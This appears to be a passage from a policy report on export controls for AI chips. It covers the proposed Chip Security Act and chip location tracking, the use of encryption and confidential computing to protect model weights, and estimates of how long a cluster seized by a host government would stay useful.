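Some policymakers want chips to have a built-in shut-off. This would give the US much more control over new sites, since it could stop a cluster even after a seizure. It would also give every host government a strong reason to buy other chips, and it would not affect chips already installed.

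### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips. It was not yet law on 4 December, but Faisal reports that the text of the defence bill that includes it could come out within days.

The main technical dispute is whether chip tracking works well enough to require. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said its staff never put it in writing.

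The dispute could decide what the law does in practice. Under the House committee version that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. The department could choose the method, and none of the options would turn a chip off. If Commerce accepted the industry's view, it could settle for occasional audits. Nvidia's announcement three weeks after Foster's interview makes that view harder to defend, since the company is now imposing location checks on its own customers.

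### What encryption of model weights protects

A host government that seized a cluster might also get a copy of an American model. The files are small compared with the hardware. One of Meta's recent models has about 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), which at two bytes each take up 4 terabytes and fit on a single large data-centre drive. With a readable copy, the government could run the model at any other site with suitable chips.

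Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. A lab can encrypt its weights on disk and while sending them over a network. Confidential computing, a newer technique, also protects the weights while the model is running. The chip decrypts them only inside protected hardware, and the lab can withhold the key until it has checked that the hardware and software are the ones it expects.

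How well encryption protects a model's weights depends on who holds the key. If OpenAI kept the key to GPT-5.2 in the United States, a government that seized the machines in the UAE would probably find only unreadable files. OpenAI could also refuse to release the key again after a restart, which would prevent the model from loading. If a local operator held the key, encryption would still protect the weights from a thief, but not from that operator or a government that could give it orders.

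Encryption also protects only what the lab has encrypted. Labs save checkpoints throughout a training run, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. If the lab left some checkpoints unencrypted to save time, a new operator with the training code could resume the run from one of them.

Encrypting the weights protects a lab's lead, but it does not enforce a slowdown, because it does not keep the chips idle. A government that could not read any of the American files could still erase the drives and run a different model, such as one of the many that anyone can download.

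### How long a seized cluster would stay useful

No government appears to have taken over a large AI cluster from a US operator, so the estimates below are rough. They assume the United States cuts off new chips and support and the site keeps its power and cooling.

| Use | The local operator stays | A government takes over a US-run site without help |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | About a year, if the site is big enough and an experienced lab moves in | Probably not at all in the first six months, and unlikely after that |
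| Smaller training runs | Within days or weeks, for three years or more | After some weeks or months, for three years or more |
| Running existing models | Within days, for perhaps five years | After some weeks or months, for perhaps five years |

Frontier training would be the first use to end, because the seized cluster would fall far behind the largest clusters before many of its chips failed. The size of the largest known cluster has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a seized cluster that matches the largest today would be a quarter of the largest one's size in 14 months. Over the same period, it would lose only 4–10% of its chips to faults at the rates in the table above. If a slowdown also stopped US clusters from growing, the seized cluster would stay competitive for longer, and chip failures and missing updates would become the main limits.

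Finding qualified staff is the bigger obstacle at a US-run site. Few teams have trained a frontier model, and most of their members work for the labs that would be slowing down. A government could try to hire some of them or invite a lab from another country, but either would take time. A six-week pause like Anthropic's would probably be over before the cluster was working again.

Smaller training runs can use only about 500 chips. *LLM360 K2* used 480 and kept 32 spare, and the team dealt with hardware problems almost every week. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes another run on 504 chips. Even in the pessimistic case based on IBM's rates, a 30,000-chip cluster would still have about ten times as many chips after three years as the K2 run used.

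The UAE already has people with some of the experience needed to run a cluster without its US operator. Abu Dhabi's AI university backs LLM360, and the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. However, neither LLM360's models nor Falcon 180B was at the frontier, and the institute relied on Amazon to run the hardware.

Running existing models is the easiest use, because one copy of a model needs only a small part of the cluster. If a chip fails, only the copy using it stops. The operator can move working chips into the remaining servers as the cluster shrinks. By the fifth year, the chips would cost far more to run per answer than new ones, which would matter to a company but perhaps not to a government that had no other supply.
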